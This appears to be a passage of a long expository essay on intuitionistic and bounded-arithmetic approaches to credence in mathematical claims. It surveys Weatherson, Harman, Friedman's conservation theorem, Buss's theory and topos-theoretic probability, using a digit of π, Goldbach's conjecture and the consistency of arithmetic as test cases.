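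The proof is valid, but two of its premises are doubtful. One is that a collection of tickets is worth the sum of their separate values, which Weatherson admits is unrealistic. Suppose someone needs $2 for a bus fare and has equal credence in A and B. Two tickets on A have the same summed value as one on A and one on B, but this person may well prefer the first pair, because the mixed pair might pay only $1. Weatherson needs the assumption to calculate a collection's value from credences in single claims.

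The other premise is that bookmakers and bettors are honest and "logically proficient", so that a ticket on A pays whenever A follows from something people already know. This again assumes logical omniscience, but with intuitionistic consequence. The stages of a Kripke model contain every consequence of what mathematicians have established, however long the derivation, so they do not represent what real mathematicians know.

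Weatherson also considered defending the axioms without appealing to bets, by treating credences as weights on the stages of Kripke models. It is easy to prove that such credences satisfy the axioms, but the proof is not constructive, which is awkward for a theory aimed at intuitionists. Weatherson left open whether every function that satisfies the axioms arises this way.

### Discovery or truth?

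The idea of settling bets only when the truth is discovered comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Weatherson illustrates it with bets on whether a particular man committed a murder. The winning ticket pays $1 plus interest from the day of the bet, so nobody loses by waiting. It can still be reasonable to offer less than 50 cents for a ticket on his guilt and less than 50 cents for one on his innocence, because the truth may never be discovered. The objection that whoever sells both tickets at such prices is sure to lose money assumes that one of them must eventually pay, which is the point in dispute.

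Harman argued that if degrees of belief are dispositions to bet, then explaining the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" in terms of probability leads to intuitionistic logic. Harman took this as a reason to abandon such explanations, not as an argument for intuitionistic probability.

A natural reply to Weatherson's use of the argument is that a credence in A should be about whether A is true, while the price of a ticket also reflects the chance that anyone will find out. Suppose a classical reasoner has credence 0.6 in A and thinks there is an even chance that somebody will settle the question, whether A is true or false. This reasoner will pay 0.3 for a ticket on A and 0.2 for a ticket on not-A, just like the intuitionist in the three-stage model. Making the tickets refundable if nobody settles A does not separate the two reasoners either. Weatherson keeps the usual definition of conditional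 credence, P(A given B) = P(A and B)/P(B), so the intuitionist's price for a refundable ticket on A is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The two reasoners disagree only about what the tickets are bets on. The classical reasoner is certain of "A or not A" but will pay only 0.5 for the ticket, regarding it as a bet that somebody will prove or refute A. The weights on the stages are an ordinary probability distribution, so an intuitionistic credence in A is the same number as a classical credence that inquiry will establish A. Harman's point is a good reason to price tickets intuitionistically, but it is a reason to have intuitionistic credences only for someone who already thinks that mathematical truth requires proof.

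The accuracy argument in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* cannot settle this, because it takes the possible truth values as given. If A is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which, the argument supports classical credences. The betting rule does have the practical merit in mathematics that a bookmaker can check a proof, while nobody can check whether an unproved claim is true.

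### Doubt about the logic itself

A reasoner may be unsure whether classical or intuitionistic logic is correct. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, treat this like uncertainty between two scientific theories. The reasoner has one set of credences for if classical logic is correct and another for if intuitionistic logic is, and averages the two sets, weighted by their credence in each logic.

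Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.95 in classical logic. If classical logic is right, A has probability 0.6 and not-A has 0.4. If intuitionistic logic is right, the three-stage model applies. Then

P(A) = 0.95·0.6 + 0.05·0.3 = 0.585,

P(not A) = 0.95·0.4 + 0.05·0.2 = 0.39.

The sum is 0.975, so the average is not a classical probability function. Jehle and Weatherson prove that such an average is always an intuitionistic probability function. Whatever follows intuitionistically also follows classically, so both sets of credences satisfy the axioms for intuitionistic logic. Each axiom is an equation or inequality that still holds after averaging. However, someone with credence 0.95 in classical logic cannot have credence below 0.95 in "A or not A".

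Doubting a logic is different from doubting a theorem. Williams's *Rational Illogicality* calls the first kind of doubt "clear-eyed logical uncertainty" and illustrates it with the liar sentence. The argument starts from "the liar is true or it is not", derives a contradiction from each alternative, and concludes that the contradiction holds. A person can follow every step and begin to doubt the first line because the argument ends in a contradiction. More calculation won't remove this doubt, because the person has not overlooked anything. Someone who wonders about a remote digit of π doesn't doubt the logic, and a long enough calculation would settle the question.

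Averaging over logics does not account for uncertainty about unproved theorems. Jehle and Weatherson's reasoner knows everything that follows in each logic, so the average assigns probability 1 to every theorem the two logics share, proved or not. Adding more logics would lower some of these probabilities, but which ones would depend on where the logics differ, regardless of how long the proofs are.

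Jehle and Weatherson wanted this result for a debate about perception. Suppose someone looks down and sees a mole on their thigh. According to dogmatism, the appearance alone can justify believing that the mole is real. If the mole is real, then V is false, where V is the claim that the person is a brain in a vat receiving the appearance of a mole. But V predicts the appearance, so on a classical account the appearance raises the probability of V and therefore lowers the probability of not-V. It is then hard to see how the appearance could justify believing not-V.

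In intuitionistic probability, evidence can raise the probability of both V and not-V by ruling out a stage at which neither is settled. Martin Smith's *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism* gives a model with three stages, each of weight 1/3. Nothing is settled at the first stage. The appearance holds at the other two, with V true at one and refuted at the other. Conditioning on the appearance removes the first stage and raises both V and not-V from 1/3 to 1/2. Jehle and Weatherson show that, given even the slightest doubt about classical logic, the appearance can raise the probability of not-V.

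Smith doesn't think this rescues dogmatism. It works only if the person was less than certain of "V or not V" before looking, became more confident of it on seeing a mole, and had also doubted the sentence "there appears to be a mole or there does not". Intuitionistic logic does not guarantee these sentences, but it gives nobody a reason to doubt them. An intuitionist can still be certain that they are either wearing socks or not wearing socks. Intuitionistic probability permits credences in A and not-A that add up to less than 1, but the reasoner needs a reason for this in each case. For an open conjecture, one reason could be that no method is sure to settle it.

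### Probabilities of derivation

Charles Morgan and Hugues Leblanc had already combined probability with intuitionistic logic in a different way. As Weatherson describes it, they imagine a machine that stores an unknown set of sentences, possibly a contradictory one. Pr(A, B) is the highest price someone would pay for a ticket that pays if the stored sentences together with B intuitionistically imply A. Their rules include:

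- Pr(A, A and B) = 1;
- Pr(A, B and E) · Pr(B, E) = Pr(B, A and E) · Pr(A, E);
- Pr(if A then B, E) = Pr(B, A and E).

*Probability theory, intuitionism, semantics, and the Dutch book argument* (1983) shows that functions satisfying Morgan and Leblanc's constraints can take any finite number of values, or infinitely many. The rules thus leave plenty of room for intermediate probabilities, but they also imply that evidence never lowers a probability:

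1. By the third rule, Pr(if E then A, A and B) = Pr(A, E and A and B), which is 1 by the first.
2. Apply the second rule to A and "if E then A", given B. This yields Pr(A, (if E then A) and B) · Pr(if E then A, B) = Pr(A, B). Since the first factor is at most 1, Pr(A, B) ≤ Pr(if E then A, B).
3. By the third rule again, Pr(if E then A, B) = Pr(A, E and B). So Pr(A, B) ≤ Pr(A, E and B).

Even if E is a counterexample to A, discovering E cannot make A less probable. This makes sense for the machine, because an extra premise never stops a conclusion from following, and contradictory premises entail everything. But it is a bad way to form opinions about a conjecture. Weatherson adds that if contradictions have probability 0 on consistent evidence, then not-A has probability 0 on any evidence consistent with A, however much that evidence counts against A. Morgan's later co-author Edwin Mares told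 Weatherson, however, that these theories had the technical purpose of generalising some of David Lewis's results about conditionals.

*Cost-Based Intuitionist Probabilities on Spaces of Graphs, Hypergraphs and Theorems* (Goertzel, 2018) bases a measure on the work a derivation takes. Goertzel represents statements as networks of nodes and links, and rules of inference as operations, each with a cost, that turn one network into another. A theorem's cost is that of the lowest-cost sequence of operations leading to it from the axioms. Goertzel argues that one can rescale these costs to obey the addition rule, and concludes that a theorem's probability is in essence proportional to the length of its shortest proof. The numbers have no natural maximum, so scaling them to lie between 0 and 1 requires something like a limit on proof length.

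With a limit of a thousand steps, a theorem whose shortest proof has ten steps would get about 0.01, and one that needs 900 steps would get about 0.9. These would be perverse credences, since the easiest theorems would be the least probable. Weatherson's axioms give all theorems probability 1. Goertzel's ordering has this direction because anything derived from a statement must have a higher measure than the statement, much as a conclusion must be at least as probable as its premises. The construction also treats two statements as independent whenever neither ranks above the other, even if their proofs share most of their lemmas. The length of the shortest proof is a reasonable measure of difficulty, but it helps little with an open conjecture, because anyone who knows the length has usually found the proof.

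## Intuitionistic credence tested on three kinds of claim

Weatherson's axioms work with any logic and contain no arithmetic. To get credences in D, G and C from them, we have to add the axioms of Heyting arithmetic to what the reasoner accepts, so that "B follows from A" means that Heyting arithmetic proves "if A then B". Credence in D must then be 0 or 1, as in the classical case. Credence in G differs from the classical credence only if Peano arithmetic cannot settle G.

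### Claims that a calculation settles

Heyting arithmetic does not assume excluded middle, but it proves many instances of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* outlines the proof. Induction shows that any two numbers are equal or unequal, so equations satisfy excluded middle. If A and B each satisfy it, so do "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". If a property satisfies it for every number, so do "every number below n has the property" and "some number below n has the property", because one can raise n by 1 at a time and check the new case. Heyting arithmetic therefore proves "A or not A" whenever every quantifier in A has an upper limit. D is such a claim, since one can calculate in advance a limit on the steps needed to find the digit.

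Heyting arithmetic proves a disjunction only when it proves one of the two parts. Since it proves "D or not D", it must prove either D or not-D, and the axioms require credence 1 in whichever it proves and 0 in the other. Certainty about "D or not D" alone would allow intermediate credences, such as 0.1 in D and 0.9 in not-D.

### Friedman's theorem and Goldbach's conjecture

The choice of logic matters very little for G, even though G is about all even numbers and no single calculation proves it. This follows from a theorem about claims of the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x, y) = 0", where a finite calculation gives the value of F. Heyting arithmetic proves every claim of this form that Peano arithmetic proves.

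Logicians knew this before the 1970s, but their proofs needed a delicate analysis of Heyting arithmetic. Friedman (1978), in *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions*, gave a short proof. Let E be the sentence "there is a y such that F(x, y) = 0", and suppose that Peano arithmetic proves E for arbitrary x.

1. Gödel's translation turns the classical proof of E into a proof of not-not-E in Heyting arithmetic.
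2. "Not E" means "if E then 0 = 1", so not-not-E is the sentence "if (if E then 0 = 1), then 0 = 1".
3. Pick any sentence A and replace every equation Q in the proof by "Q or A". Heyting arithmetic proves the altered versions of its own axioms, and the rules of inference still apply, so it also proves the altered conclusion.
4. Let A be E itself. Then "0 = 1" becomes "0 = 1 or E", which is equivalent to E. The altered version of E is also equivalent to E.
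5. The conclusion has therefore become "if (if E then E), then E". Since "if E then E" always holds, Heyting arithmetic proves E.

G has the required form because it asserts that for every even number above 2, there exist two primes with that sum. So if Peano arithmetic proves G, even indirectly, Heyting arithmetic proves it too. If Peano arithmetic refutes G, it proves that some even number is a counterexample. Heyting arithmetic then also proves that a counterexample exists, which it can do only if it can prove that a particular number is one. In both cases, the two logics require the same credence in G.

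Mathematicians rarely work only in Peano arithmetic, but Friedman's method also applies to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. If G has a proof in that theory, it also has one in the intuitionistic version.

If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes G, classical and intuitionistic logic both allow any credence in G. The intuitionist may then also be less than certain of "G or not G".

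### Where the two logics disagree

Peano arithmetic and Heyting arithmetic start to differ in which theorems they prove when claims have one more quantifier. Consider the claim that for every computer program there is a number y such that, if the program ever halts, it halts within y steps. Peano arithmetic proves this easily, by taking y to be the program's running time if it halts and 0 if it doesn't. But whenever Heyting arithmetic proves that every x has a suitable y, some program computes y from x. A program that computed y here would tell us which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so Heyting arithmetic does not prove the claim.

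Fujiwara and Kurahashi (2021) show in *Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic* that such disagreements are unavoidable without more excluded middle. If a theory between Heyting and Peano arithmetic proves all of Peano arithmetic's theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", where the remaining condition can be checked by calculation, then it also proves excluded middle for every claim that some number passes a computable test.

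A classical reasoner must be certain of the claim about halting times. An intuitionist may give it credence 0, because Heyting arithmetic is consistent with an axiom that refutes it. Jehle and Weatherson leave quantifiers out of their account partly because a sentence with quantifiers can be contradictory in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic. I doubt that the two reasoners really disagree about the claim. The intuitionist takes it to mean that there is a method for finding y, and the classical reasoner also gives credence 0 to the existence of such a method.

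C is a better test, since both sides understand it the same way and neither theory settles it (assuming that what they prove about numbers is true). In the classical account, someone with credence 0.99 in C must have credence 0.01 in not-C. An intuitionist may have credence 0.99 in C and 0.002 in not-C, leaving 0.008 for the possibility that nobody ever settles C.

This extra freedom has no obvious use. Weatherson's tickets pay on proof, so their value depends on which proofs count. If only proofs in Peano arithmetic count, a ticket on C pays only if C is false, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If proofs in set theory count, C is a theorem, and by Friedman's result it is also a theorem of intuitionistic set theory, so both logics require credence 1. Any doubt is then about the consistency of set theory, where the same problem arises.

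### Stages of proof search

The best reply on behalf of intuitionistic credence is that real mathematicians don't know everything that Heyting arithmetic proves. The stages of a Kripke model could instead represent what people have actually worked out by a certain time. Jehle and Weatherson's models allow this, because they are built from sentence letters with no internal structure. So let D be such a letter, and suppose there are three stages:

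| Stage | Weight |
|---|---|
| Nobody has computed the digit | 0.80 |
| Someone has computed it, and it is 7 | 0.02 |
| Someone has computed it, and it is not 7 | 0.18 |

The reasoner's credence is 0.02 in D, 0.18 in not-D, and 0.2 in "D or not D". Given that somebody computes the digit, credence in D is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If the reasoner were certain that somebody would compute it, their unconditional credence in D would be 0.1. This account allows credence in D to be strictly between 0 and 1, so it passes the test that Heyting arithmetic failed.

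However, the model no longer satisfies the axioms of arithmetic. One of the last two stages contradicts them, since Heyting arithmetic refutes either D or not-D. The first stage is also impossible, because every stage of a model of Heyting arithmetic must contain either D or not-D. This follows because Heyting arithmetic proves excluded middle for every claim without quantifiers (Khaniki 2020, *Not all Kripke models of HA are locally PA*).

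We can write D as the equation d = 7, where d is the digit. This equation does not hold at the first stage, so d and 7 are different numbers there, but they become equal at the second stage. In Heyting arithmetic, however, any two numbers are equal or unequal at every stage, and unequal numbers stay unequal. The proof uses induction, so the model must violate either induction or one of the simpler axioms.

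Giving up the axioms may be acceptable, because no actual person knows all their consequences. But the intermediate credence comes entirely from treating D as a bare letter, and a classical reasoner who does the same can coherently have credence 0.1 in D and 0.9 in not-D. Intuitionistic logic adds only the option of doubting "D or not D", and an intuitionist has no reason to doubt it, since a calculation is sure to settle D.

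Bare letters also have no connections, so someone has to add each link, such as the one from D to "the digit is odd", as a separate rule. This is in effect Hacking's proposal again. Adding the link from G to the weaker claim L lets a proof of L raise credence in G, but the model doesn't determine the weights.

The economist Kislaya Prasad's *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) presents a decision theory in which preferences depend on a stage of knowledge or deduction. Two gambles may be incomparable at some stages, which is different from being equally good. The usual theorem that a rational agent maximises expected utility then fails. Prasad restores it by assuming that, around every stage, the agent either prefers some gamble to another or is indifferent between all of them. Even then, particular gambles may remain incomparable. This describes a person who cannot yet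 say whether a ticket on D is worth more than 10 cents, but such a person has no credence in D to evaluate.

### Strict finitism

A more radical reply is to weaken arithmetic as well as its logic. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended intuitionism by arguing that the meanings of mathematical statements must come from constructions people are capable of carrying out. *Feasible constructivism* (Gorbow and Linnebo, 2026) starts from Dummett's own worry that this argument proves too much. If "capable" means capable in practice, the argument seems to support strict finitism, which accepts only numbers people can actually construct and statements they can actually verify.

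Dummett objected that strict finitism leads to a version of the paradox of the heap, which he named Wang's paradox. The number 0 is small, and if n is small then so is n + 1, so every number is small. Crispin Wright replied in 1982 with a semantics that resembles a Kripke model. *Wright's First-Order Logic of Strict Finitism* (Yamada, 2024) describes each stage as containing the numerals people have constructed and the equations they have verified, with each step adding exactly one numeral or equation. A and B can each be verifiable when "A and B" is not, because work on one claim may use up the resources needed for the other. For example, someone might have time to calculate either of two digits but not both.

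This is a realistic picture of limited reasoners, but it gives poor credences in D. In Wright's semantics, "not A" holds at a stage if no further work that people could do in practice would verify A. D can be written as "there is a calculation of the digit that ends in 7". That calculation takes more than 10^100 steps with known methods, so nobody could carry it out, and not-D holds at every stage. The same reasoning rules out each of the other nine digits. Each of these ten negations therefore has credence 1, and D has credence 0, however one distributes weight over the stages.

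The account handles digits within practical reach no better. People can verify only true equations, so if such a digit is 3, no stage contains the claim that it is 7, and that claim has credence 0. The weights can represent doubt about how much of the calculation people will finish, but not about its result. Yamada reconstructs Wright's logic within ordinary mathematics and gives a complete set of rules for it, but does not cover theories of arithmetic or add weights.

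### Bounded arithmetic

Gorbow and Linnebo propose feasibilism, a position between strict finitism and intuitionism. On this view, a construction is acceptable if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times a fixed power of the length of its input. This is the usual definition of feasible computation in computer science, and it avoids Wang's paradox because it sets no largest number.

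Formal theories of this kind go back to Rohit Parikh, who argued in 1971 that exponentiation is not feasible in the way addition and multiplication are. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) recounts how Parikh restricted induction to formulas whose quantifiers all have upper limits. If the resulting theory proves that every x has a y satisfying a given formula of this kind, it also proves that such a y exists below a fixed polynomial in x.

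Samuel Buss refined the approach in the 1980s. In Buss's theory, induction passes from a number to the numbers with one more binary digit, so it reaches 10^100 in 333 steps instead of 10^100. This induction applies only to claims whose true instances have short, quickly checkable evidence. Buss proved that a computer can calculate a function in polynomial time exactly when the theory can define the function by such a claim and prove that it has a value for every input. Changing the logic again makes little difference, because the classical and intuitionistic versions of Buss's theory prove the same claims of this kind, by a theorem of Jeremy Avigad that Gorbow and Linnebo cite.

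Buss's theory leaves open some general laws that Peano arithmetic settles. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that every number above 1 that fails a certain polynomial-time test for primality is a product of two smaller numbers. If Buss's theory proved this law, the proof would yield a polynomial-time method for factoring, and much of cryptography assumes that no such method exists. If that assumption is right, Buss's theory neither proves nor refutes the law, and any credence in the law is coherent. Similarly, a proof of G that needs stronger induction would not force credence 1 in G.

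But Buss's theory does settle D. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) places the theory between Peano arithmetic and Robinson arithmetic, which has basic rules for addition and multiplication but no induction. Even Robinson arithmetic proves the result of every finished calculation, so it settles D if D is written as a suitable formula. A mathematician needs nearly the reverse. Nobody doubts that composite numbers have factors, but people do doubt whether a particular hundred-digit number is composite, and Buss's theory settles every such case.

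Nobody appears to have built a system of credences on strict finitism or bounded arithmetic. To leave D open, such a system would have to limit the length of proofs as well as the strength of the axioms, and then a version of Wang's paradox returns. Suppose the digit is 7, and let Sₖ be the conjunction of the first k lines of a proof of D. Each Sₖ implies the next in a single easy step. Credence in S₁ is 1, so if credence may never fall from one conjunction to the next, it is still 1 when the proof reaches D.

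One way to avoid this problem is to let credence fall by up to 10^−100 at each step. A gambler who exploited a single step would gain almost nothing, and over 10^100 steps credence could fall from 1 to 0. Credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in D would then both be acceptable.

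## Truth values and probability in a topos

A topos is a mathematical universe that resembles the universe of sets but has its own logic, which is in general intuitionistic. Many toposes have truth values besides true and false, and these are candidates for probabilities. Andreas Döring and Chris Isham constructed a topos with exactly one truth value for each number from 0 to 1, but its "and", "or" and "not" do not obey the laws of probability. Other researchers define probabilities inside a topos separately from its truth values, which gives a sound theory of probability but still requires someone to choose the probabilities.

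### Sets that change over stages

At each stage of a Kripke model, some sentences hold and others do not yet. A topos can extend this idea to all mathematical objects. If the stages are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a set in the topos consists of an ordinary set for each stage and a rule that carries each element to an element at the next stage. New elements may appear and two elements may merge, but no element may vanish. A chapter on MIT OpenCourseWare introduces a similar universe of sets whose elements can change through time. A graph in that universe also changes through time.

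In ordinary set theory, a one-element set has two subsets, itself and the empty set, which correspond to true and false. In the topos, the one-element set has one element at every stage. Each of its subsets either stays empty forever or gains the element at some stage and keeps it. The truth values are "never" and, for each n, "from stage n on". If x and y are different elements until they merge at stage 5, the truth value of "x = y" is "from stage 5 on". "Not x = y" never holds, because it requires x and y to stay different at all later stages. So "x = y or not x = y" also holds only from stage 5 on.

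If a space replaces the stages, the objects are sheaves. A sheaf assigns a set of data to each open region of the space, and data on overlapping regions combine in exactly one way if they agree on the overlaps. For example, a sheaf can assign to each region the continuous functions on it. The truth value of a claim is the largest open region on which it holds. Prasad considers the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 1, which agree only at x = 1. A single point is not an open region, so the truth value of "f = g" is the empty region, the same as for a contradiction. This makes sense if measurements can only locate x within some interval, because no measurement could then confirm that f and g agree.

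"Topos" is Greek for "place". Alexander Grothendieck invented the concept for algebraic geometry, in which people often ask where something is true and not just whether it is, as *Topos Theory in a Nutshell* explains. William Lawvere, who was looking for foundations of mathematics based on functions instead of membership, came across Grothendieck's work in 1966. Much of ordinary mathematics carries over to any topos. According to Topos Institute's *Liberating synthetic quasi-coherence from forcing* (2025), an argument about sets does so as long as it avoids excluded middle and the axiom of choice.

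### The truth values of D, G and C

In a topos of sheaves, D (the claim about the remote digit of π), G (Goldbach's conjecture) and C (the consistency of Peano arithmetic) are each true everywhere or nowhere, so none of them has an intermediate truth value, even if it is an open problem.

The natural numbers of the topos are the ordinary ones at every stage, so no two of them merge and no new ones appear. An equation between two particular numbers is therefore true everywhere or nowhere, and, as in Łukasiewicz's logic, connectives and quantifiers never produce a third truth value from these two. This argument uses excluded middle outside the topos, because it assumes that the instances of a general claim are either all true or not all true. *Exploring mathematical objects from custom-tailored mathematical universes* (2022) suggests that we might use only intuitionistic logic outside the topos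 as well. We could then no longer assert that G is true everywhere or nowhere, but we would still have no third value to give it.

Some toposes, such as the free topos, do not consist of sheaves over ordinary sets. The truth values in the free topos are the sentences of intuitionistic higher-order arithmetic, with sentences counted as the same truth value if the theory proves them equivalent. This theory also quantifies over sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on. If it neither proves nor refutes G, G has an intermediate truth value. D cannot have one, because the finished calculation supplies a proof or refutation. C cannot have one either, because the theory proves it. Higher-order arithmetic can define truth for sentences of Heyting arithmetic and prove that all theorems of Heyting arithmetic are true, so it proves Heyting arithmetic consistent. Gödel's translation extends this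 result to Peano arithmetic. The proof works in any topos that has natural numbers, so C is true in all of them.

At most, then, a topos allows G to have an intermediate truth value. That value is a class of equivalent sentences, and it does not indicate whether a ticket on G is worth 90 cents or 10.

### One truth value for each probability

Döring and Isham (2011), in *Classical and Quantum Probabilities as Truth Values*, started from a problem in cosmology. A physicist can often explain a probability of 0.3 as a frequency in many repetitions of an experiment, but a cosmologist has only one universe to study and no observer outside it. Döring and Isham therefore wanted probabilities to describe the tendencies of events in the world to occur, rather than anyone's knowledge.

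1. Take the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 as the points of a space. Count as open only the intervals (0, r), with r from 0 to 1, where (0, 0) is the empty set.
2. Any union of these intervals is again such an interval, and so is the intersection of any two, as the definition of a space requires. Intervals that include their upper end would not work. The union of all (0, r] with r below 0.3 is (0, 0.3), which does not include its upper end.
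3. In the topos of sheaves over this space, the truth values are the open sets. There is one for each number r from 0 to 1, and there are no others.
4. Let μ be an ordinary probability measure on events. At stage r, collect the events whose probability is at least r. The claim that an event S belongs to the collection then has the truth value (0, μ(S)).

One can think of stage r as a standard of likelihood. An event with probability 0.3 meets every standard up to 0.3 and none above it.

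The construction solved a technical problem with an earlier topos for quantum theory, in which truth values recorded only which claims were certain. Suppose one source emits particles in two states with weights ½ and ½, and another emits the same two states with weights ¾ and ¼. The same claims are certain for both sources, so their truth values in the earlier topos were the same. Once Döring and Isham added the intervals, each quantum mixture had its own truth values.

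The map from probabilities to truth values preserves order, so a more probable event has a higher truth value. The connectives are another matter. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" takes the largest open interval that does not overlap the given one. Every non-empty interval (0, r) overlaps (0, 0.3), so the negation of 0.3 is 0. Compare this with an event A of probability 0.3, whose complement has probability 0.7:

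| Operation in the topos | Result | Corresponding probability |
|---|---|---|
| "not" applied to 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "not" applied twice to 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "or" applied to 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| "and" applied to 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

These results correctly describe whether the individual events meet the standard, but they don't give the probability of the combined event. "At least one of the two events meets the standard" is true for standards up to 0.7. But if each of the ten possible values of a remote digit has credence 0.1, applying "or" to all ten gives 0.1, when it should give 1 because one of the ten must be right.

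Döring and Isham acknowledge that the measure μ does not respect the connectives. They regard it as a coincidence that the numbers from 0 to 1 form a Heyting algebra, and they write that the role of this structure in their account is not entirely clear. They recover part of the addition rule for infinitely many events. When each event in a sequence contains the one before, the truth value of their union is the union of their truth values. This condition is weaker than additivity, because the square of a probability also satisfies it. For example, the condition allows heads and tails to have the value 0.25 each while "heads or tails" has the value 1, so the addition rule has to come from μ.

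The construction therefore turns a credence of 0.1 in D into the truth value (0, 0.1) only if some measure already assigns D probability 0.1. If the measure respects the axioms of arithmetic, D has probability 0 or 1, so its truth value is the lowest or the highest.

### The argument on LessWrong

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong, jollybard, spent about two years working on the use of category theory in logic, partly to find a topos that could represent beliefs. The attempt failed, and in *Why Rationalists Shouldn't be Interested in Topos Theory* jollybard argued that topos theory is useless for rational belief, for three reasons.

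The main reason is that when truth values match the numbers from 0 to 1, the order of the numbers determines "and" and "or", and the table shows that these are not operations on probabilities. This argument is correct, and it rules out reading the truth values as credences and the connectives as rules for combining them.

Next, jollybard objected that provable sentences have the highest truth value, 1, whereas a careful reasoner should never be completely certain. One commenter replied that any theory of probability needs the value 1, since the probability of X given X is 1. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a better rule, which allows a credence of 1 in a claim that somebody has proved and 0 in one that somebody has refuted. A topos wrongly assigns 1 to every provable sentence, including those that nobody has proved, which is again logical omniscience.

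The last objection is that a reasoner should be able to think about its own beliefs, so jollybard wanted a topos that contains a copy of itself. A topos of sheaves over a space is at least as large as the collection of all sets, so it is too large to be one of its own objects. A small topos such as the free one might contain a copy of itself, though jollybard did not claim to know. A commenter thought this demand unreasonable, because universes of sets do not contain themselves either, and pointed out that every topos contains its own truth values as an object.

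One of two constructive suggestions that commenters also made was to add multiplication as a second kind of "and". A standard construction extends it from the numbers to all the sheaves. If two remote digits of π each have credence 0.1 of being 7 and are treated as independent, multiplication correctly gives 0.01 for both being 7, whereas the topos's own "and" gives 0.1. But multiplication also gives 0.01 when either claim is combined with itself, and the result should then be 0.1.

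Multiplication also has its own conditional. If A has value a and B has value b, the value of "if A then B" is the largest number c, up to 1, for which c times a is at most b. This is b/a when b is smaller than a, and 1 otherwise. With credence 0.96 in L, the weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture, and 0.90 in G, "if L then G" has the value 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94. Bayes' theorem gives G the same credence once somebody proves L, but this match depends on G implying L. If D and the claim that the same digit is an 8 each have credence 0.1, then "if the digit is a 7, then it is an 8" has the value 1, although the two claims exclude each other. Negation does not improve either, because "not A" means "if A then 0 = 1", so the negation of a claim with value 0.3 has the value 0/0.3, which is 0.

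No other connectives would help, because the credences in two claims do not determine the credence in their conjunction. The commenter who proposed multiplication thought the resulting topos deserved serious study, but nobody appears to have published a theory of belief based on it.

The other suggestion was to keep probability separate from the truth values, do ordinary mathematics inside a topos, and ask what logical induction looks like there. Nobody appears to have carried this out either. Another commenter pointed out that truth values form an algebra, whereas probabilities are measures. A measure assigns numbers to the members of an algebra, and mathematicians had already worked out how to define measures inside a topos.

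### Measures inside a topos

The usual definition of a probability measure requires the probabilities of an event and its complement to add up to 1. In a topos, a region and its negation may not cover the whole space. Steven Vickers, and Thierry Coquand with Bas Spitters, therefore used valuations, which assign a number from 0 to 1 to every open region of a space. Valuations obey Weatherson's axioms for intuitionistic probability, with regions in place of sentences. In addition, the value of the union of a growing family of regions must be the least upper bound of the regions' values.

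Vickers showed that the valuations on a space themselves form a space, and Coquand and Spitters proved that a valuation carries the same information as an integral. Both proofs are constructive, so they hold in every topos with natural numbers.

The truth values of a sheaf topos are open regions, so a valuation can assign numbers to them. The weights on the three-stage Kripke model are an example. The credence of 0.3 in A is the probability of the truth value "proved", and the connectives do not have to calculate probabilities. This answers jollybard's main objection.

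This approach does not help with arithmetic, because D, G and C are each true everywhere or nowhere in a sheaf topos, so every valuation gives each of them 0 or 1. This is stricter than ordinary probability, which at least permits doubt about C. Getting a credence of 0.1 in D requires replacing D with a bare letter, as in the Kripke model of people searching for a proof, and choosing the letter's truth value and weight by hand.

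Another difficulty is that credences cannot change from day to day if they are ordinary real numbers in a topos whose stages represent days of inquiry. Such a number divides the fractions into those below it and those above it, and in a topos of growing sets both collections can only grow. If the number rose, some fraction above it would end up below it and so leave the upper collection, and if it fell, some fraction would likewise leave the lower one.

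Valuations usually take their values in the lower reals, which are specified only by the fractions below them. A lower real can rise over the stages but never fall, so credence in G could grow as computers verify more even numbers but could not drop to 0 when somebody finds a counterexample. One could instead use a pair of bounds that move towards each other, much like the belief and plausibility of a depth-bounded reasoner. Credences could also go up and down if the days were ordinary numbers inside the topos and not its stages, but then one could write down the same list of daily credences in ordinary set theory, without a changing universe.

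### Random variables over changing sample spaces

In *Equivalence and Conditional Independence in Atomic Sheaf Logic*, Simpson (2026) takes each stage to be a sample space, a set of outcomes with a probability measure. One moves to another stage by adding detail, such as a second coin toss. Any random variable on the first space also defines one on the second. Conversely, a variable on the second space that depends only on the first toss must come from a variable on the first space. This is the sheaf condition, and Simpson calls objects that satisfy this condition probability sheaves.

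The logic of this topos can express three relations between random variables. Two variables are equal if they agree with probability 1. They are equivalent if they have the same distribution, as two tosses of a fair coin do. Two variables can also be independent given the value of a third. Simpson proves general laws about these relations, including a principle of independent existence. The simplest form of the principle is that for any variables x and z, there is a variable y that has the same distribution as x and is independent of z.

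Simpson's topos has classical logic, with only two truth values, although it contains all the usual random variables. For example, if x and y are independent tosses of a fair coin, they agree with probability ½, and no added detail can change this, so "x = y" is false and "not x = y" is true. The number of truth values matters little for probability. Two are enough in Simpson's topos for ordinary reasoning about distributions and independence. Döring and Isham's topos has a truth value for every number from 0 to 1, but its connectives cannot express addition.

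One could model ignorance about a remote digit of π by a random variable that takes each of the ten digits with probability 0.1. The logic would then help work out what follows from, for example, treating two such digits as independent. But the digit is a fixed number d, and "d = 7" is either true or false in this topos, just as it is outside. The same applies to G and C. The credence of 0.1 is an assumption of the model, and whoever builds the model has to justify it.

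In *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, Ho, Wu and Raad (2026) use probability sheaves to reason about programs that make random choices. They interpret a program's result as a random variable. When the program draws a random number, the sample space gains a new, independent dimension. Statements that were true before the draw remain true afterwards, just as sentences established at one stage of a Kripke model remain established at later stages.

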